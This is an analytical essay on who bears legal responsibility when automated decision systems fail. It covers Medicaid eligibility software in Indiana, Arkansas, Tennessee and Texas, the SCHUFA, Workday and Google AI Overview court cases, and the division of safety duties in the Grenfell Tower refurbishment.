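In 2006 Indiana hired IBM to modernise applications for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash assistance. The system automated claims processing but did not use machine learning. IBM supplied the technology and also administered part of the process. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices*, IBM's work led to long delays in meeting applicants and processing their claims, mismanaged documents and high staff turnover.

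The contract was meant to last ten years, but the state ended it in 2009. In 2010 the two sides sued each other for breach of contract on the same day.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price of the contract over ten years | $1.3 billion |
| What IBM had received when the state ended it | $437 million |
| What the state claimed from IBM | Over $170 million |
| What IBM claimed from the state | Almost $100 million |
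| Damages the court awarded the state | $128 million |
| Unpaid fees and other sums the court credited to IBM | $49.5 million |
| What IBM owed after subtracting that credit, before interest | Over $78 million |

The contract price comes from the Indiana Supreme Court (2016), and the next three figures come from a 2014 Indiana Court of Appeals ruling. The last three come from Case Clips' *Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State* (2019), a summary by the state's court office, and Barnes & Thornburg's *State of Indiana Awarded $128 Million in IBM Case*, written by the state's lawyers.

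IBM replied that the design, which the state had proposed, had been doomed to fail. The appeals judges rejected this argument because IBM had accepted the proposal and taken $437 million while assuring the state that it could do the job. Their answer seems right for a supplier of IBM's size, which could have refused the work or insisted on changes before signing. It would be harsher on a small software firm that had no say in what the agency asked for.

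The courts disagreed for years about whether IBM had committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to defeat the purpose of the contract. After a six-week trial, the trial judge decided in 2012 that it had not. The appeals court reversed that finding in 2014. The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court* quotes the court's chief judge, who wrote that "the heart of this contract was to provide services to the poor" lawfully. The state supreme court agreed in 2016 that the breach was material. IBM still kept $40 million in assignment fees, because the state had benefited from being able to take over some of IBM's subcontracts.

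A lower court then calculated the damages in 2017, and the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) upheld the result. Only a dispute over interest on the money credited to IBM remained. The court modified its opinion on that point in an order on rehearing, *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), but the Indiana Court of Appeals (2020) considered interest again in December 2020, eleven years after the state ended the contract.

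Even so, the state had an effective remedy because it had a signed contract, its own records of IBM's performance and lawyers who could litigate for a decade. IBM would have to return a little under a fifth of what it had received, before interest. But the $128 million compensated the state for its own losses, and families who had gone without food stamps in 2008 received none of it.

### Indiana: Sheila Perdue against the state

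Sheila Perdue, a woman with disabilities, left a benefits office thinking she had provided every document the agency wanted. Months later she received a notice that her benefits would end because of a "failure to cooperate". The ACLU of Indiana, the civil liberties group that represented her, says tens of thousands of people with severe disabilities had similar experiences. It sued the state agency in 2008, while IBM was still working for the state.

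A 2010 ruling of the Indiana Court of Appeals describes the trial court's reasoning. The trial judge accepted that one of the notices lacked detail but thought the agency's procedures as a whole gave people due process. He ruled against the agency because it had violated Perdue's rights under disability law and had denied food stamps to people who *failed* to cooperate, when he thought federal law allowed this only if they *refused*. The difference matters to people who cannot find a payslip or cannot read the request for one, because they may have failed to cooperate without refusing.

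The Indiana Supreme Court changed much of the lower court's ruling in March 2012. According to Case Clips' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), it found that the denial notices did not explain enough, an argument the recipients had lost in the lower court. It let the agency keep denying food stamps for failure to cooperate, and it upheld part of the ruling in Perdue's favour. According to the ACLU, the decision led the agency to change how it takes in applications.

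From 2010 to 2012, Indiana was defending the fairness of its automated process in one lawsuit while arguing in another that IBM had run the modernised system badly enough to break the contract. The two positions were technically compatible, because Perdue's case concerned the wording of notices and the rule on cooperation, while the IBM case concerned delays and lost paperwork. But admitting failures to recipients might have exposed the state to more claims, even though the same admissions would have helped it against IBM. Recipients therefore could not count on the state to share what it was learning about its supplier.

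### Arkansas: an algorithm that sets hours of care

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people on Medicaid with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to assess how much help each person needed. In January 2016 the state merged two older programmes into ARChoices and began to set the hours with an algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal Medicaid agency had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool. The method, known as Resource Utilization Groups, is a fixed classification that does not learn. It uses a person's assessment to place them in a group, and the group determines their hours.

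About 8,800 people were in the programme, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. Some of them alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the 2017 appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

Brant Fries, a professor at the University of Michigan, led the design of the method, and a separate company turned it into software for Arkansas. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the recipients' litigation had exposed two faults in that software. The company had used a version of the method that left out problems related to diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave incorrect hours to hundreds of people, most of them too few. The company's president accepted that the cerebral palsy fault was the company's mistake. On diabetes, he said the company had believed it was doing things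 the right way.

It is hard to say who should have noticed the error. Fries, who did not run the Arkansas software, told Lecher that explaining the algorithm to the people it affected was a job for those who put it into use. The company could test its code only against its own understanding of the method, which was wrong. The department could have compared people's hours before and after the change and asked why those with cerebral palsy had lost so many, but it had adopted the tool to replace that kind of judgement. The recipients noticed because they were left without help, but they could see only the result.

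A nurse who knew the person would probably have been the best check on the algorithm, but the federal agency ruled that out. When a judge barred the algorithm in May 2018, an agency official told the state's Medicaid director in an email, quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that Arkansas "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". There is a serious argument for this rule, because two people with the same needs should not get different hours depending on which nurse visits. But the agency could have barred nurses from setting hours while still letting them hold back a result that looked wrong and make somebody check the code.

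### Why Arkansas lost

Seven recipients sued the department in January 2017, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour that year. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rule behind the algorithm. He barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule and a legislative committee approved it later the same week.

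A week after his first order, Griffen again told the department to stop and demanded that its lawyers explain why he should not hold it in contempt of court. He then held it in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that decision in April 2019. In a dissent reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the chief justice wrote that the department appeared to have "circumvented" Griffen's order by going to the legislature. A spokeswoman for the department said the majority had made the right decision.

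The state lost on this ground because it had not published the rule correctly, so the algorithm's accuracy did not affect the outcome. The ruling therefore did not assign responsibility for the coding faults involving cerebral palsy and diabetes. Notice might still have helped to catch them, since a doctor or a disability group reading the proposal could have asked why diabetes was missing. But a published rule would not necessarily reveal a mistake that a programmer made later.

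Neither the company nor Fries was a defendant. The orders could stop the department from using the algorithm, but could not settle what the company owed the department for the bad code, or what either owed the people who had gone without care.

### Tennessee: who decided what the software did

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2012 the state began looking for a company to build a new system to decide who qualified. The consulting firm Deloitte designed and built the system, called TEDS, following guidance from the federal Medicaid agency, and still maintains it. TEDS went live across the state in 2019. It applies a chain of rules written by people, uses no machine learning, and can decide a case without human review.

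In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, had the final say over the design of TEDS and still approved every update. If the EU AI Act covered TEDS, TennCare would probably count as both its "provider" (the Act's term for the developer) and its deployer.

The case is a class action on behalf of everyone TennCare has removed since 19 March 2019, except people who asked to be removed. Judge Waverly Crenshaw held a five-day trial in November 2023 and ruled in August 2024. The evidence showed several kinds of failure.

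Some disabled people qualify for TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, because they once received a federal disability payment. For years its eligibility system, TEDS, did not reliably load the markers that identify them, and TennCare did not fully correct one of these faults until April 2023. Staff could find the markers elsewhere in the data, but they did not always look. In May 2023 an employee checked the "normal place" for Patrick Guyton's marker, found nothing and wrongly began ending his coverage. His mother wrote the relevant facts in the margin of a form, but TennCare still sent a termination notice. She appealed, and he kept his coverage during the appeal.

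When TennCare moved its records into TEDS, it merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number in the old system. TennCare then sent her letters to the wrong address. Because she did not answer them, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children in August 2019. TennCare had no way to tell which households it had mixed up, and it relied on the people affected to appeal or reapply. That was a poor safeguard because the main effect of the fault was to send their warning letters to the wrong address.

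In its notices, TennCare told everyone it removed that it had looked at them "for different kinds of coverage". Crenshaw found this misleading because TEDS could not reliably check some of those kinds. Until December 2022, the notices also cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the particular rule that applied, and more than 179,000 people received notices with this citation. Hagan admitted that federal law required a specific citation but testified that other changes to the system had seemed more urgent. Deloitte may have programmed the notices, but on this evidence TennCare chose to leave them unchanged.

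TennCare also had plenty of warning. Between March 2019 and October 2022 it received 88,604 timely appeals and resolved 84% of them in the person's favour without a hearing. Some of those people may only have needed to send a missing document, so the figure is not an error rate, but it should still have prompted someone to ask why so many decisions were changed after an appeal.

### "Cannot divorce itself from TEDS"

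TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, argued that TEDS was designed to consider every category of eligibility, and that its errors came from inaccurate data, worker mistakes or other defects. Divided oversight invites this kind of argument, because blame can be shifted among the software, its data and the staff. Crenshaw rejected it, writing that TennCare "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers", so their mistakes were TennCare's.

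The judge found for the claimants on nine of the fifteen issues, and held that the state had violated federal Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He acknowledged that TEDS works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people. He treated TennCare's slowness to fix the defects as a fault in itself, because the agency had known about them.

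That reasoning helps claimants, who don't have to work out who wrote which code. It also meant that the judge never had to examine Deloitte's part. He found "programming errors and design defects", but the only defendant was Smith, in his official capacity. Nobody tested Deloitte's possible defense that it built what Hagan approved, or Hagan's that she relied on the experts she had hired.

The state can discipline its contractors. Another company, Automated Health Systems, runs TennCare's call centre with about 400 workers, who are not eligibility specialists. One of them told Davis that she could only reapply, although she could also have appealed. In January 2022 TennCare put the company under a corrective action plan because it responded inconsistently to disabled callers. The plan ended two months later. The official in charge of civil rights compliance thought it had been unnecessary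 and did not regularly check on the company afterwards. Until three days before the trial, she was the only employee in her office and had more than fifty contractors to oversee.

### What the Tennessee claimants can get

The claimants asked the court to reinstate people who had lost cover until TennCare could reassess them properly, and to make TennCare tell them how to apply to the state for past benefits. They did not ask for damages. Suing an official in his official capacity is a recognised way around a state's immunity, but it leads to orders about future conduct, not compensation.

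TennCare had restored coverage to the people named in the lawsuit, usually backdating it. Backdated coverage can pay old bills, but it can't make up for missed treatment. Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, avoided care for two months because she could not pay for it. Davis missed an operation that TennCare had already approved. By the time her coverage returned, she was pregnant and could not have the operation, and she later had serious complications that it would have prevented.

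Crenshaw sent the two sides to mediation over how far an injunction should go, as the claimants' lawyers at Selendy Gay (2024) announced. In its last brief before the ruling, TennCare (2024) had objected that the claimants wanted it to reinstate hundreds of thousands of people, none of whom had testified. In September 2024 the judge approved an *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024), which clarified that his ruling was not yet final and that the time to appeal would begin only after he entered a final judgment, once the mediation had succeeded or further proceedings had ended. More than five years after TEDS went live, the claimants had proved that the state broke the law, but the judge had not yet ordered it to restore anyone's coverage.

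### The complaint about Deloitte in Texas

Three advocacy groups sought action directly against the supplier, Deloitte. In January 2024 they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, to investigate the company over TIERS, the system that decides Medicaid eligibility in Texas. National Health Law Program, EPIC and Upturn's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that TIERS caused serious financial and medical harm to hundreds of thousands of people, and contrasts this with Deloitte's description of its system as consistent and accurate.

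This approach avoids the obstacles in the other cases. The groups need neither a contract with Deloitte nor proof that it exercised state power, because the FTC can act against an ordinary company for misleading claims about its product. It also suits cases against a supplier with many customers. EPIC (2024) says that Deloitte provides similar software in at least 20 other states, and cites a programming error that came out in the Tennessee lawsuit. A judge in Nashville can deal only with Tennessee, but the FTC could investigate whether the same error exists in other states.

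Deloitte rejected the complaint. Its spokeswoman, Karen Walsh, told Axios that its technology helps deliver benefits to millions of families every day and that the company was proud of its work (*Software errors forced many to lose Medicaid, complaint to FTC alleges*, 2024). The same article reports that Texas had removed 61% of the people whose eligibility it reviewed after the pandemic, the highest rate in the country. A state's policies and staffing also affect how many people lose coverage, so that figure does not show that the software was at fault.

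Other evidence suggests that the problems extend beyond one state. In *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, Pradhan and Liss (2024) drew on state audits, court documents and interviews. They found incorrect notices, misaddressed letters and systems that froze for hours, and reported that repairs could take months. In October 2024, less than two months after the Tennessee ruling, the three groups sent the FTC *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint*, which cited harm in Texas and across the country.

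The complaint has had no visible result. The National Health Law Program's *FTC Complaint* (2024) page lists the original filing and the supplement, but no decision. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not prove inaction. The groups cannot force the FTC to act, and the people who lost their coverage cannot sue Deloitte under the FTC's statute because only the government can enforce it.

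## Courts on the defence that someone else makes the final decision

The people who lost Medicaid in Tennessee sued only the state, so Deloitte never had to argue in court that TennCare made the decisions. Three other private companies have had to make similar arguments. SCHUFA, a German firm that calculates credit scores by statistical methods, said that banks decide who gets a loan. Workday, an American company that sells hiring software that uses machine learning, said it was not the employer of the people its software screened. Google said readers can check its AI-generated search answers for themselves.

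All three defences have failed so far. SCHUFA lost before the European Union's highest court. The rulings against Workday and Google are early ones that no appeal court has reviewed.

### SCHUFA: "the bank decides"

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose which factors it counted and how heavily, because it considered them trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

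The applicant complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost in 2020 and went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the central question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered it in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023.

The case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA had not made one, and a bank employee's signature on the refusal might have kept Article 22 from applying at all.

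The CJEU went through the article's three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. On the third condition, the effect on the person, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

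The judges assessed automation at the point where SCHUFA calculated the score, so it did not matter whether someone at the bank also looked at the file. The ruling is a serious problem for any scoring firm that relies on a human being involved later. Rotterdam defended its welfare model by saying that the algorithm never decided anything, which would be harder to argue today.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if SCHUFA were right that only the bank made the decision. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank would owe it but could not provide it, because it generally does not have it. The judges called this "a lacuna in legal protection". They also thought that treating the score as mere preparation would invite companies to circumvent Article 22.

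### What the ruling requires, and where it stops

Scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these obligations now fall on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". This is awkward because the reviewer may then work for SCHUFA, where she can correct a score but cannot grant a loan.

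The ruling has two limits. First, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders' behaviour. If lenders routinely weighed payslips and savings against the score, the same calculation might not count as one. Second, SCHUFA is a "controller" under the GDPR because it keeps its own files on consumers and decides how to use them. The software company in the invented benefits case never handles live data, so the ruling would probably not affect it.

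The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the existing provision regulates how companies use scores, not how they produce them. The German government proposed a replacement in 2024, but the bill lapsed with the early election of February 2025.

OQ herself gained little. SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score, and the CJEU awarded her nothing because it was only interpreting the law.

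### How much a scoring firm must explain

A right to an explanation is of little use if the firm can refuse every request by claiming a trade secret. The CJEU addressed this problem in a February 2025 case. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her credit standing as insufficient. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

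Under the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm has to describe the procedure it actually applied in a way that lets her see which of her data it used and how, so sending her the formula would not be enough. The firm might, for example, tell her how a different income figure would have changed the result. If it believes the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much she may see.

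OQ had faced this obstacle. Under the 2025 ruling, SCHUFA could still claim secrecy, but someone else would decide whether the claim was valid. The ruling also goes further than Article 86 of the AI Act, which entitles people to an explanation only from the deployer. If an outside firm had scored the cleaner with the duplicated wage using its own files, she could ask that firm directly which income figure produced her score.

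### Workday: "we are not the employer"

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley is Black and over 40 and has a disability. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

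He alleges that the software has a disparate impact, meaning it disproportionately screens out a protected group, whatever anyone intended. But the federal laws he relied on mainly bind employers. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* recounts Workday's argument that it could not be liable because it was not an employer for these applicants.

Mobley's lawyers proposed two ways around that problem. One was to call Workday an "employment agency", which the same laws also cover. Judge Rita Lin rejected this in July 2024 because nothing supported the idea that Workday recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

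The other theory was that Workday acted as its customers' agent. The statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Lin asked whether employers had delegated to Workday a function they would traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting some candidates and advancing others is such a function. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated part of it, so Workday could count as their agent and therefore as an "employer" under the law.

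The agency theory applies only when a product does part of the employer's job. A company that sells a spreadsheet would not become an agent even if a manager used it to sort applicants by age, because the manager would still be doing the screening. The theory also makes a vendor's advertising a legal risk. A company that promises to handle the first round of selection for its customers is offering to take on a delegated task, and would then struggle to argue in court that the customers did all the work themselves. FAST's defences in Michigan conflicted with each other in much the same way.

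Lin ruled on a motion to dismiss. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a defendant making this kind of motion argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every allegation were true. So Lin accepted that the theory could work in law, but she did not find that any employer had delegated anything or that the software discriminates.

### From one applicant to possibly millions

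On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim for applicants aged 40 and over. It may cover millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Unlike in an ordinary class action, people have to opt in. Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's side, gives the deadline for doing so as 7 March 2026.

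Certification matters here because Workday's customers differ. Some could switch the AI features on or off, according to Midpage's summary of the order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. This is a reason to treat each employer's applicants separately, and similar differences had defeated the class action in Michigan. Lin thought the applicants had enough in common at this stage because they were all challenging the same recommendation system. The decision is provisional, and Workday can present its own evidence after the parties have exchanged documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

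Suing the vendor suits an applicant who suspects a pattern across a hundred rejections from different employers. He would otherwise need a hundred lawsuits, and each employer could truthfully say that it had turned him down once. Only the vendor has data on what its software does across all the employers.

In January 2026, HR Dive reports, Workday argued that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. This defence does not depend on who makes the final decision. Two federal appeals courts have read the statute that way, although neither covers California. Lin refused to dismiss the age claim in March, and Bussing, who read the order after seeing excited press reports, described its effect as "not much, carry on". But if a higher court accepts Workday's argument, the collective action would probably fail even if the agent theory survived.

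The next ruling, in June 2026, was more important for vendors. Workday argued that it should not be liable under California's employment discrimination law if its customer would not be. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, Lin rejected this because in California an agent that performs employment functions can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. She also let applicants from other states bring claims under California law, since they alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the system from its California headquarters.

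Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck allegations about Workday's own hiring because both went beyond the changes she had permitted to the complaint. She allowed a claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer, who alleges that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. Workday had argued that the plaintiff had no permission to add these allegations, but had not disputed that they were sufficient.

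At the end of 2026 the case is still in its preliminary stages, and no court has decided whether the software disadvantages anyone. The plaintiffs have also lost the support of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws. The agency backed Mobley early on and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms, but it later deleted that guidance, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop relying on disparate impact.

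### Google: "users can check for themselves"

The third case concerned Google's AI search answers, which Google both builds and runs, so there could be no dispute over how oversight was divided between companies. Google instead tried to place responsibility on the people who read the answers.

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a term that Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary its AI writes from web pages, above the links. The overview began with "Yes" and included the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies accused of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

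The publisher and its subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February produced much the same text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop spreading most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). Until then German courts had usually treated search engines as indirect contributors to other people's falsehoods that had to act only when notified of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly responsible because they regarded the overview as Google's own statement. It had its own wording and structure and, most importantly, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The judges added that only Google has influence over the AI and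 its algorithms.

Google's lawyers argued that sensible users can check the summary against the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges conceded that users may be able to do this, but a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused because others could have discovered that it was false. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers, which can be liable for a front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges also noted that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link.

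A deeper weakness of the defence is that readers make very poor overseers. They have no training and no duty to check the summary, and if it is wrong, the publisher is harmed rather than the reader. A reader who spots the mistake can correct only her own impression, and the next person to search will see the same text. The caseworker with two buttons is in a similar position, although she can at least prevent the harm in the file in front of her.

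The judges also worried about a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for falsehoods that took some effort to uncover. Google could have found them just by comparing its text with its own sources.

The publishers won, but two of the contested claims failed and they had to pay 20% of the court fees. The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, since these publishers had complained twice. The publishers had asked for an injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation, rather than damages.

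### No appeal, and courts that disagree

The ruling is not under appeal. A Google spokesman said the company would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*), but Google settled with the publishers before a higher court could rule. Neither side would explain why or say whether the settlement involved any payment, according to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*.

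German courts have taken different positions on AI search answers.

| Court | Dispute | View of the AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Invented customer criticism of a company | Attributable to Google, which must act once the victim shows that it is false |
| Munich, May 2026 | Publishers linked to scams | Google's own statement |
| Berlin, June 2026 | Perfume brands named beside cheaper imitations | A new format for search results |
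| Aachen, September 2026 | A doctor confused with another professor | Google's own statement, following Munich |

The Berlin judges thought that Google had no "decisive influence" over what the answers contain, which directly contradicts the Munich ruling. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the company chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers appear. That seems right as a description of the technology. But the two results are easier to reconcile than the reasoning, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and the summary had repeated its sources fairly accurately, so there was no invented claim for anyone to answer for.

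The Aachen case better tests the idea that users can check AI answers. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than an AI Overview, attributed another man's criminal conviction to a former chief physician. The articles it linked never mentioned the physician. He sent Google a detailed explanation in August, but Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that Google declined to act, even after a formal warning from the physician's lawyers. The court issued its order without first hearing Google, which can still contest it.

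### Influence, delegation and the power to correct

The three defences sound alike, but the courts tested them by asking different things.

| | SCHUFA | Workday | Google (Munich) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supposedly decides or checks | The bank | The employer | The reader |
| What the court asked | How much does the score influence the outcome? | Did employers hand over part of their own job? | Whose statement is it, and who can change it? |
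| Basis for the answer | A finding about how banks behave | Allegations that nobody has yet tested | The text, compared with its sources |
| What the claimant gained | Rights against the scoring firm | Permission to continue the lawsuit | An order to stop |

Under the SCHUFA test, the score makes the decision when the caseworker approves every flag, because her approval makes no difference to the result. Under the Workday test, the agency has arguably delegated the selection of suspects to the software, although a court would want to know what the contract and the sales material promised. The Munich test works less well because neither the software company nor the agency can fix the problem alone. The company can redesign the screen, and the agency can move the threshold or correct the wage records.

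Asking who alone can correct the system therefore gives the clearest answer when one company both builds and runs it, and helps least when two organisations divide the work. The questions about influence and delegation were designed for relationships with several parties. They also help injured people, because they add a responsible party without releasing the first one. The bank still has duties under the GDPR, and Duane Morris warns employers not to assume that their liability ends with the vendor.

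### Arguments against holding the vendor responsible

The main objection to these rulings is that they can make vendors answer for choices they cannot see. One bank might refuse everyone who scores below a fixed figure, while another uses the same scores as a starting point for a conversation. SCHUFA does the same work for both, but the first bank's practice makes that work a regulated decision. Workday's position could be harder, because its customers choose which features to use. The plaintiffs allege that its software absorbed employers' biases, so a vendor might be held liable for bias that began with a customer.

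This objection is serious in general but weaker in these cases. The Wiesbaden court described how banks normally behave, which a credit agency would almost certainly know. A vendor can also ask customers how they use its product and write limits into the contract. Where it could not have known about a use, the law could reduce its share of liability, as Colorado's relative-fault rule does based on whether the developer intended, documented or advertised the use. The agent theory has no such rule so far, and if the Workday case reaches judgment, Lin or an appeal court may have to decide how far Workday is liable for settings that a customer chose.

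A related worry is that vendors will make their tools only appear less influential. If liability depends on influence, a company has a reason to add a disclaimer, more switches and a compulsory human click, even if customers keep following the score. It also has a reason not to monitor how customers use the tool, because the findings could later be used to prove what it knew. Courts can look past cosmetic changes by examining outcomes, as the CJEU did, but claimants then need evidence of how often the human disagreed with the score, which usually only the deployer has.

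Vendors will also try to pass the cost to customers through indemnities, which Duane Morris advises employers to review.

AI companies raise a different objection. As Kumari summarises it in *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong*, generative AI is probabilistic, its answers vary, and nobody can guarantee that they are all accurate. A strict rule might therefore lead companies to withdraw a service that is usually right. Google's lawyers told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but they offered no evidence, and the judges pointed out that people could search the web perfectly well without the AI overviews.

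The Hamburg court's approach is a possible compromise. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that Google is not liable for every error but must act once the victim specifically demonstrates that a claim is false. Google therefore does not have to check every answer in advance, and a similar duty might suit vendors who cannot see what their customers do. The approach disadvantages people who do not know that there is anything to complain about. The doctor in the Aachen case learned of the false conviction only because a colleague pointed it out, two months after he had left the hospital.

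## How construction, building sites and road haulage divide safety duties

The judges in the SCHUFA, Workday and Google cases had to decide after the event which company was accountable for a result. Industries where several firms have long worked around the same physical danger try to settle more of this beforehand, with mixed success. Many of the firms that refurbished Grenfell Tower in London had safety duties, yet a fire there killed 72 people. Rules for American building sites and Australian road haulage make it harder for a firm to argue that somebody else was supposed to check.

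### Grenfell Tower: relying on someone else's check

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a council-owned block of flats. The Tenant Management Organisation, which ran the block for the council, had refurbished it between 2012 and 2016 and covered it in new cladding. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) identifies the cladding panels, which had a polyethylene core between aluminium sheets, as the main reason the fire spread so quickly.

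Rydon, the main contractor, had the broadest duty. Its contract made it fully responsible to the TMO for the design, including work others had done before it arrived. Yet none of its employees had any substantive knowledge of the building regulations, and Rydon conceded that in substance it had provided only a management service. Rydon's Simon Lawrence told the architect in spring 2014 that the company did not normally appoint fire engineers, because it assumed someone had established that the design was safe before its appointment. He thought building control, the council department that approves building work, was responsible for identifying any defects.

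Nobody had established that the design was safe. The fire engineering firm Exova had written an outline fire strategy that did not mention the cladding. The strategy gave only a provisional opinion that the refurbishment would not make fire spread more easily over the outside of the building. Exova promised to confirm this in a later version, which it never produced. At a meeting on 1 April 2014, Rydon promised to contact Exova. It repeated the promise at several later meetings but never did so. The minutes of the April meeting wrongly recorded that the fire strategy was complete.

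The detailed design of the cladding involved two more firms, the architect Studio E and the cladding subcontractor Harley. Rydon assumed that Harley would raise any concerns about Studio E's work but never asked it to check that work. Studio E reviewed Harley's drawings only for obvious errors and consistency with its architectural intentions. In September 2014 the two firms could not settle how to design the barriers that stop fire spreading through the gap behind the panels. Exova advised the design team by email, based on incomplete information. Lawrence was content for Studio E to get this advice free but decided that Rydon would not pay for any.

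Building control should have caught the mistakes before work started but did not. However, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry also found that Rydon had fundamentally misunderstood building control's role by assuming it would eventually find defects.

Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the Inquiry's finding that Arconic, which made the panels, and Kingspan, which made some of the insulation, pursued "dishonest strategies". The strategies succeeded largely because the organisations that certified building products were incompetent and insufficiently independent. One of them, the British Board of Agrément, issued misleading certificates for products from both companies. Designers who relied on those certificates were depending on an organisation that had a commercial reason to be lenient, because it needed manufacturers as customers.

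The Inquiry thought that Rydon should have drawn up a "matrix of responsibilities", a table showing which firm was responsible for each part of the work. Without one, the firms that designed the cladding did not recognise that they were responsible for several critical fire safety decisions, including whether the cladding complied with the regulations. A matrix would have settled in advance which firm would answer for each failure, much as Thompson wanted for officials.

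After the fire, the companies continued to blame each other. Morby reported in *Grenfell Tower firms accused of merry-go-round of buck passing* that the Inquiry's chief lawyer, Richard Millett, accused every firm critically involved in the project of trying to shift the blame. He excepted only the council's building control department, which admitted its failure.

### Reforms since the fire

The government banned combustible cladding on new residential buildings above 18 metres in 2018. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a new Building Safety Regulator must approve work on "higher-risk" buildings, mainly tall residential blocks, before it starts and again when it is complete. The lead designer and the main contractor also have statutory duties.

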